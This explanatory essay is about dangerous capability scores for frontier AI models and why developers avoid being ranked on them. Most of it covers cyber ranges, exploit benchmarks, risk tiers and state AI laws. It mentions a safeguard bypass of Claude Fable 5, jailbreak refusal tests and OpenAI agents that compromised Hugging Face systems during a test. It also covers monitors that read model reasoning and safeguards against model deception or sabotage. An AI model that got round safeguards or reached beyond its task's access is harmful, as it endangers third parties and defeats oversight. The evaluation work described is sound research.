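# Why frontier AI developers resist being ranked on dangerous capability scores

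## What is a dangerous capability score, and what would ranking developers by it mean?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them test new models, often before release, for skills that could help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working on a biological weapon. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations, and their results are dangerous capability scores. A higher score means the model is better at the harmful skill, and good behaviour does not raise it.

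Developers publish many of these scores, but readers usually can't use them to rank one company's models against another's, because the companies choose different tests, run them differently and describe the results in different terms. It is harder to establish whether they do this to avoid comparison.

### From test to score

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* defines an evaluation as a structured test of what a model can do in a given domain. The usual domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI that carries out AI research on its own. The Forum is an industry body whose members include several frontier AI developers.

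The simplest kind of evaluation is a set of questions. One set that the Frontier Model Forum gives as an example asks a model to troubleshoot problems in virology, using images as well as text. A tester feeds the questions to the model, marks the answers and reports the share that are right. Marking is easy when the questions are multiple choice. For open-ended questions, as AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains, a second AI model can do the marking from an expert's rubric, and the testers check its marks against those of human experts. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body. It dates from 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, by its own count.)

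The resulting percentage means little without a baseline, which is a human or earlier-model result to compare it with. For the virology questions, the baseline comes from medical professionals. If they averaged 20%, a model that scored 40% would have doubled their result, even though 40% would be a mediocre score on a school exam. But answering virology questions is much easier than helping a novice work with viruses. AISI warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. It supplements them with expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model at length, and with uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Uplift studies come closer to measuring how much a model would help a novice, but they are slow and expensive, so most published scores come from cheaper methods.

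Evaluators can test cyber skills more realistically because a computer network is easy to imitate. A cyber range is a simulated network that experts build with weaknesses in it, so that a model can attempt a whole attack. AISI arranges those weaknesses into a chain that begins after the attacker has gained access. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

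*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes such a test. An agent program gives the model a standard kit of hacking tools, and the model works through reconnaissance, credential theft and movement from machine to machine until it can extract data from a protected database. The 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, so a run that stops halfway still earns a partial score. Each run may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

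In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps; the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. AISI has since built harder ranges, including one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. For GPT-6.2 Astra that meant all 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

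All these numbers depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. Testers can improve the prompts, add software tools, allow more attempts, use more computing power, or train the model further on similar tasks. They can also remove its safeguards, because a refusal would otherwise count as a failure and make a capable model look incapable. Developers therefore keep "low-refusal models", the Frontier Model Forum's term for versions with reduced safety restrictions, for testing. AISI found that raising the cap on computing power changes both the capability that a test measures and how fast the frontier appears to move.

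A score therefore depends on both the model and the tester, and it is usually safest to read it as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. There are exceptions: for example, the score will be too high if the test questions have leaked into the model's training data.

### Who does the testing

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They report results mainly in system cards (also called model cards or model reports), which they publish with a model to describe its testing and risks, and sometimes in blog posts and launch announcements. Government institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart CAISI run their own tests and publish some of the results; the two have jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Specialist firms also test models. Irregular, for example, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports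 that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside testers are less independent of developers than this division suggests. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports experts' view that developers give outsiders access to proprietary models voluntarily. A tester can buy ordinary access to a product, but only the developer can provide a version with its safeguards off, so the developer can decline the most informative kind of outside test.

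### Capability score, safeguard score, risk tier

Public discussion of how "dangerous" a model is tends to confuse three things. A capability score measures what the model can do. A safeguard score measures how well the model's protections stop misuse, for instance the share of harmful requests it refuses. A risk tier is a label that records which capability threshold the developer thinks the model has reached. The developer sets these thresholds in its safety framework, a published policy that requires stronger protections at each threshold.

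OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which appeared shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, includes all three. It gives Astra a capability score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 newer flaws. The paper also gives a safeguard score: Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick or pressure a model into giving forbidden help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI placed Astra in its Critical tier for cybersecurity, having assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High threshold. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad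 goal.

OpenAI assigned the Critical label by judgement, drawing on several tests and expert assessments, rather than by applying a formula to the ExploitBench score. The label describes what Astra could do without its safeguards, so OpenAI could apply it and still release the model, on the ground that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. Astra is both more capable and better protected than GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the three measures alone shows whether the public is safer as a result.

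Models with similar capability scores can have very different safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models from three companies on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 45%. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 and the other two complied with fewer than 15%. The test was a demonstration, not a proper risk assessment, because the team had no access to versions without safeguards and used harmless-looking questions as a substitute.

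To see how far the orderings can diverge, suppose that three developers each have one model and, generously, that all three label their risk tiers low, medium and high.

| Invented model | Capability score: attack tasks solved, safeguards off | Safeguard score: harmful requests refused | Risk tier, set by its own developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% (1st) | 85% (2nd) | Medium (2nd) |
| Model B | 60% (2nd) | 70% (3rd) | High (1st) |
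| Model C | 40% (3rd) | 95% (1st) | Low (3rd) |

Model A is the most able attacker, Model C has the best protection, and Model B has the highest risk tier. Both Model A's and Model B's tiers can be correct, because Model B's developer may call a model high-risk once it solves half the tasks, while Model A's developer waits for 90%. Which model is most dangerous depends on the situation. If a thief steals the models and strips out the safeguards, only the capability column matters. If an ordinary user types harmful requests into a public chatbot, the safeguard column matters a great deal. The tier column is the least useful for comparison, because it reflects each developer's caution as well as each model's ability.

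### What a ranking requires

A ranking is a public ordering of named models or developers by their scores on the same test under the same conditions. Ranking developers also requires a rule for turning model scores into a company score. The obvious rule is to use each company's strongest model, but that leaves open whether unreleased models count.

Ranking developers requires testing every model on the same version of the same test. A headline could say that a model beat a government hacking test whether it finished The Last Ones or Zero Energy, but these are very different achievements. Elicitation has to match as well. In AISI's chart for The Last Ones, some older models had at most 10 million tokens per run and the newest had 100 million, so the chart is a fair comparison only up to 10 million tokens. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers may run and score the same benchmark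 inconsistently, which makes results difficult to compare without careful standardisation.

Safeguards must be off for every model or on for every model. The ranking reflects only capability when they are off. When they are on, it also reflects how well the safeguards work, so a strong model that refuses most of the test may rank below a weak one that attempts every task.

Finally, a ranking needs names, and a product name may not be precise enough. AISI retested Mythos Preview using a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3. With ten attempts each, that gap could easily be luck. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier one never finished it, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. If a ranking listed only "Mythos Preview", readers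 wouldn't know which checkpoint's result it used.

Much of what gets published doesn't compare developers. Irregular's comparison is careful and uses the same snapshot of the test for both models, but both models are OpenAI's. The Zero Energy results also cover only OpenAI models so far, although AISI expects to test other companies' models in future. These results show how fast one developer is progressing, but not where it ranks among its rivals. Some outside bodies do publish rankings across companies.

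### What counts as resistance

A developer resists a ranking when its actions keep one of these requirements from being met. It may leave results out of its system card, or drop a test it used to report. It may describe results with labels that have no equivalent at other companies. Or it may agree to an outside test only if the published results omit its name.

Developers seldom say that they object to being ranked, so the evidence has to come mostly from what they do, including what they leave out of their reports. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 7 specified what access and resources the testers had. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether two scores are comparable. They argue that developers have strong incentives to shape how others see their results, but reports from AISI and the research group Apollo Research,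 neither of which sells a frontier model, had the same gap. Experts they interviewed mentioned lack of time as one reason for thin reporting. A single missing detail is therefore weak evidence of motive, though a pattern of omissions that matched a company's interests would be stronger.

Those interests conflict because customers see a high score as evidence of a strong model, while governments see it as evidence that the model could do severe harm if its safeguards failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page lists the perfect ExploitBench result among the model's achievements, and OpenAI had previously cited the same result when explaining why Astra belonged in the Critical tier.

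## Why is a high score worth advertising?

OpenAI could treat one ExploitBench result as both an achievement and a warning because attackers and defenders need much of the same skill. A company securing its software must find the flaws before criminals do and confirm that each is real, usually by writing an input that triggers it. An attacker starts the same way, but then breaks in instead of writing a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Claude Mythos Preview, argued directly to customers that the abilities that make AI models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them "invaluable for finding and fixing flaws in important software".

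A model that finds and confirms software flaws cheaply has obvious buyers, because the work is slow and expensive when people do it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, though it admits that the figure is hard to estimate.

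A high hacking score may also impress customers who don't care about security. If models that are good at hacking are usually good at programming and reasoning too, the score is evidence of general ability, which almost every customer wants.

### How closely dangerous skill follows general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the link across 26 chat models. To get a single number for general ability, they rescaled each model's results on 12 standard benchmarks, such as maths problems and medical exam questions, to a common scale. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is (B·PC₁)ᵢ, where B is the table of rescaled results, with one row per model, and PC₁ is the list of weights. This score captured about 71% of the variation among the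 chat models.

Ren and colleagues compared models' general ability with their accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares only how two measures order the models. It is 100% when the orders match and −100% when they are exactly opposite. Every test was scored so that higher meant safer, so more hazardous knowledge lowered a model's score. The correlations with general ability were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity, which means that stronger models tended to have more hazardous knowledge. For comparison, they mention that the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

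By contrast, more capable models were, if anything, a little easier to jailbreak. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak had correlations of between −28% and −43% with general ability.

This evidence is now mostly of historical interest. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which were among the strongest open models of the time. High correlations are easier to get over such a wide range, so they don't show that a hazard score could rank three closely matched leaders by general ability. The questions also tested what models knew, not how well they could use it. Training for software engineering did not carry over to security when Wang and colleagues gave models real software flaws to reproduce in 2025. The models that specialised in software engineering reproduced at most 2% of the flaws, far behind the best general models.

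By 2026 the link also looked strong for practical hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees cyberattack skill increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result" of its broader capability, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks.

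Accounts differ on how smoothly the skill grows. The Frontier Model Forum denies that the latest models are a sudden jump. It cites a forecast from early 2025, which it considers largely right, that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year. But *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's own security research site, calls Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits a "step-change". Both may be correct. An attack needs many steps to succeed in a row, so a steady gain in general reliability can turn a model that always fails at some step into one that sometimes completes the attack.

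A developer that makes its model more useful to programmers will probably also make it better at hacking, whether it wants to or not. The developer then has to decide how to present the result.

### The launch of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and declined to release it to the public. It claimed AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had already patched both. For many other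 flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which would let it prove later what it had known, so outsiders couldn't check much of the claim at the time.

Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later that month, cost $5 and $30. Mythos Preview may have cost more to run, so the price difference doesn't show exactly how much its hacking skill was worth, but Anthropic evidently expected large companies to pay much more for the stronger model.

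Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". The accusation is understandable, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising that the model is exceptionally strong, and the organisations on Anthropic's access list were among the world's biggest buyers of software. Anthropic also mixed its warning with ordinary product claims. It cited the CyberGym benchmark to show how far Mythos Preview was ahead of its next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and boasted of the highest scores yet on various coding tasks. The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions a "striking leap in scores" in its second sentence.

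Later events made parts of the announcement look overstated. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and did better on a range of shorter hacking tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. But Fable 5 came with new safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests, and Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to build such safeguards and then release models of this class widely.

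The charge would be far more damaging if Anthropic had exaggerated the skill itself, but independent evidence suggests that it hadn't. AISI also tested Mythos Preview on "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert-level task, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. GPT-5.5's quick arrival undermines the claim to a long lead, but it also confirms that models had reached this level. The partners' discoveries are weaker evidence because they come from inside the project, but HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* puts the first month's total at more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws.

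Anthropic's stated reason for the limited release was specific. Cheng and colleagues report that in internal testing the model could turn a flaw into a working piece of an attack, then join several pieces into a complete attack. This worried the company more than the model's ability to find flaws. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar judgement. On the day of the Mythos launch, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said that OpenAI was finalising a comparable model and would give it only to a small set of companies. Either this weakens Altman's charge, or the charge applies to OpenAI too.

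OpenAI had faced the same accusation seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable prose, but held back the largest version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked on GPT-2. Some researchers dismissed the decision to withhold the model as a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In 2019 outsiders had no dangerous capability score to check and there was no government institute to produce one, so the argument was mostly about OpenAI's motives. In 2026 AISI could publish test results within days of the announcement.

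None of this establishes why Anthropic chose its wording, because a company can sincerely believe that its model is dangerous and also notice that saying so is good for business.

### OpenAI's table of June 2026

Two weeks after the Mythos launch, OpenAI showed its customers a hacking score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) begins with a table of nine benchmarks, most of them about office work, programming, web browsing and mathematics. The ninth is CyberGym, on which GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%. Much further down the page, OpenAI says it is treating the model's cybersecurity capabilities as High under its safety framework.

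CyberGym, which Wang and colleagues built at the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 open-source projects. All are old and have known patches. The model receives the code from before the patch and a text description that usually gives the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. It must write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can try an input, read the resulting error messages and try again.

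The marking is automatic. The testers run the input on the unpatched program, with extra checks that crash it when something illegal happens in memory, and then on the patched program. The model succeeds only if the unpatched version crashes and the patched one doesn't, which shows that it has triggered this particular flaw rather than a nearby one. The score is the share of flaws that the model reproduces. In the tests that Wang and colleagues ran for their paper, GPT-5 scored highest, at 22.0%.

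A high CyberGym score shows that a model can understand a large codebase and work out how to reach a known flaw in it. In the main version of the test, the model doesn't have to discover the flaw, and taking control of a computer requires more than crashing a program. The test also covers only memory errors, mostly in programs written in C and C++. These errors are serious and common, but there are many other ways to attack a network.

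On 22 June 2026 OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.5 for security work, with a record CyberGym score. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* gives the whole comparison:

| Test | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 85.6% | 83.8% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 73.1% |
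| ExploitGym | 39.5% | – | 25.95% | – | – |
| SEC-bench Pro | 69.8% | – | 63.1% | – | – |

The Decoder labels the last model Claude Opus 4, but the score matches the one OpenAI gave for Opus 4.7 in April. Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview, and customers lost access to it for a time that June. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into an attack that runs the attacker's code, which is closer to real harm than a crash. SEC-bench Pro tests longer searches for flaws in complex software. OpenAI compared itself with Anthropic only on CyberGym, where it led by 1.8 percentage points.

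That lead amounts to only about 27 tasks, if both models attempted all 1,507. If we treat each task as an independent trial, the standard error of the difference is √(0.856 × 0.144/1507 + 0.838 × 0.162/1507), or about 1.3 points, so two equally good models would end up at least this far apart roughly one time in six. The real margin of error is probably a little smaller, because both models were given the same tasks. Differences in elicitation could easily matter more than chance. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at length before acting, its score rose from 7.7% to 22.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refuses fewer security requests than GPT-5.5, so some of its lead may come from willingness rather than skill.

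OpenAI used the score to launch a range of security products. One was an update to Codex Security, a tool that scans a company's code, checks whether an attacker could reach a suspected flaw and drafts a patch. More than 25 security firms, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, joined a programme that let them build GPT-5.5 into their own products. OpenAI also offered free help to open-source projects. It gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to verified defenders and advised most customers to start with ordinary GPT-5.5. Few readers could therefore use the highest-scoring model, and its results mainly advertised OpenAI's other security offerings.

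The test doesn't fit the sales pitch well. OpenAI argued in the same announcement that the bottleneck is no longer finding flaws but patching them fast enough, yet CyberGym's main task doesn't involve writing a patch. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a version with 920 flaws that scores patching as well as discovery. OpenAI conceded that benchmarks give only a partial picture and that defenders need models that can land fixes safely. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, had already argued in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber's usefulness for long jobs, such as finding a bug, proposing a patch and testing it, matters more than benchmark gains (Grainger College of Engineering, *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense*, 2026).

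OpenAI still promoted its model with a benchmark score about two months after the accusation of fear-based marketing. Altman's launch-day post, which TestingCatalog reproduced, promised to help all companies be secure and to work with the US government, then boasted of "state of the art performance on CyberGym". His tone was much more cheerful than Anthropic's, but both companies used a hacking score to show that their model was the strongest. OpenAI evidently found the business worth pursuing, because in August *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and two new levels of access for approved defenders.

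### Biology as a market

Developers also advertise biological skill. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 reports 80.5% on BixBench, a test of bioinformatics, and 25.0% on GeneBench, a test of data analysis in genetics, up from 19.0% for GPT-5.4. The page calls the model a "bona fide co-scientist" for biomedical research, and also says that OpenAI treats its biological and chemical capabilities as High. Anthropic advertises security and biological skills together. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers the model to vetted security teams and vetted life scientists, and warns that it could be used "both for good and for harm". The sales table includes a score of 85.1% for designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common early step in making a drug.

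The tests that developers advertise seem to differ from the tests used to assess hazards. CyberGym is used for both. OpenAI puts it in sales tables, and Wang and colleagues note that developers use it for the cybersecurity evaluations in the system cards of Claude and of the Chinese models Kimi and GLM. GeneBench and BixBench test skills much further from weapons work than those AISI tests to assess the hazard. AISI asks models to write laboratory protocols, troubleshoot experiments, and answer questions on which human experts average 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

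ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, would be the natural biological counterpart to CyberGym, since drug companies and weapons makers both need experiments that work. It appears on neither the GPT-5.5 launch page nor the Mythos 5.2 product page. Two pages are too few to show that developers avoid advertising it, and they may well advertise it elsewhere.

Developers may have a commercial reason to treat hacking scores differently from scores for dangerous biology. Security firms pay people to attack their clients' networks with permission, so a model's skill at attacking is part of what they want to buy. A drug company wants a model that can design proteins and troubleshoot failed experiments, but has no use for one that can make a virus more dangerous. A developer can therefore advertise a hacking score directly, but in biology it has good reason to pick a test that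 sounds medical.

Comparisons with rivals are also rarer in biology, at least on these two pages. OpenAI gives no Anthropic or Google scores for GeneBench or BixBench, although it claims that GPT-5.5 has the top BixBench result among models with published scores. Anthropic's protein-design row covers only its own models. In cybersecurity, Anthropic does include a competitor, listing Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on a test called CyScenarioBench. According to a footnote, each company's scores come from different tasks, so the row doesn't rank the models even though it looks like it does.

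## What does a high score cost a developer?

A high hacking score can delay a model's release, restrict who may buy its best features and alarm a government. These effects usually occur because the developer's own safety framework sets requirements for models with that skill, or because someone finds a way past the safeguards, and rarely because of the score alone.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

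On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

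OpenAI had not yet established that Astra was Critical, but it started the spending because the model might be. An ambiguous result can therefore cost a developer nearly as much as a clearly alarming one, and only a result that places the model safely below the threshold keeps costs low.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. The rules required isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and encryption and other protection for its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run the model. Automated monitors began reading the model's reasoning during tasks and could trigger a review by a security team. The company also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

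OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, gives some idea of the consequences. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of smaller jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. If staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

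Astra's test results caused only part of this. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. The two-week pause followed that incident, and OpenAI would have had to tighten its security even if Astra had been poor at hacking. Other measures resulted more clearly from the rating. From 7 August, for example, OpenAI monitored everything Astra did with software tools, whereas the monitoring requirement for its other strong models covered only training and evaluation.

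On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. The company cited the ExploitBench result and sessions in which experts had the model work on a well-protected web browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

The rating then affected what OpenAI could sell. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities. Approved defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme that removes some of the usual guardrails. Everyone else got a model that could do defensive jobs such as reviewing code for security but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

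OpenAI also warned ordinary users that its safety systems would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to security. When this happened, people using ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex might have to review an action before the model could continue, while a task sent to Astra by another company's software would stop. OpenAI admitted that this was more friction than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* added that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses as attackers increasingly used AI.

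This is awkward for a company that wants to sell security products, because it has to restrict the same skill that impresses defenders. But the restriction may also benefit OpenAI. A defender who finds ordinary Astra too cautious has a reason to apply for Daybreak, and OpenAI can present the restricted version as something special.

Astra went on general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections that came with it: stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints, an alignment test that a model had to pass before staff could use it, and monitoring of all outside use that involved tools, "with significant compute cost". OpenAI evidently didn't regret the result, since it still advertised the perfect ExploitBench score on the launch page.

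It is hard to say how much time OpenAI lost because of the rating. The delay to Astra itself may have been short, since normal testing would have taken some of those 27 days anyway. The rating may have affected later models more, because OpenAI did not restart the large training run until 28 August.

OpenAI also decided for itself that Astra was Critical, without a ruling from anyone outside the company. A developer with the same results could have avoided much of the expense by interpreting its own threshold less strictly. Several new laws make it riskier to assign a tier and then ignore what that tier requires.

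### When a tier becomes enforceable

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and a developer that broke one risked little except embarrassment. But since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. This applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds and what protections it applies.

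California lets each developer set the thresholds in its own framework, which can be strict or lax. The state sets no hacking score above which a model is too dangerous to sell. But if the framework promises certain protections for any model the developer rates High, releasing such a model without them violates the framework and therefore the law. The state's Attorney General can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

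A developer could try to avoid the obligations of a high tier by assigning a lower one. This is also risky under SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and tiers depend so heavily on judgement that it would often be hard to prove a low rating dishonest. Promising less is safer still, and a developer may revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

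The first public dispute was over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had violated SB 53. It argued that OpenAI's framework required any model with High cyber capability to have safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had released this one without them.

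OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work on its own for long periods). It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. The company told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

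Both sides accepted the model's High rating but disagreed about what it required. If OpenAI had rated the model one level lower, the Midas Project could not have accused it of breaking its promise for High-rated models. The complaint therefore gives developers a reason to be careful about how they rate their models, and to write their frameworks loosely, since a vague promise is harder to break.

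The fines are small by the industry's standards. A $1 million penalty is 1% of the usage credits Anthropic offered its partners when it launched Claude Mythos Preview. A large developer probably worries more about bad publicity, legal work and a tense relationship with a regulator.

Other governments are adding to the pressure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These auditors may notice missing protections that an outside group could only suspect.

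The European Union can impose larger fines. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with a developer's duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to defining tiers of risk, tying protections to them and following the resulting framework. The Act allows regulators to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

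These laws mostly punish developers for not doing what they promised. A developer with a very high score can still comply if its protections match that score. In June 2026, however, the American government acted against one developer without any such law.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

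Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that this appeared to be the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

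The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow and that every developer's safeguards had similar weaknesses. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

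Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the results in the report. The company produced this evidence in its own defence. If the finding is right, the researchers had not reached the abilities that made Fable 5 unusual. But a government that had heard for two months how dangerous this family of models was might reasonably worry about what the next bypass would reach. The same report about an ordinary model would probably have attracted little attention.

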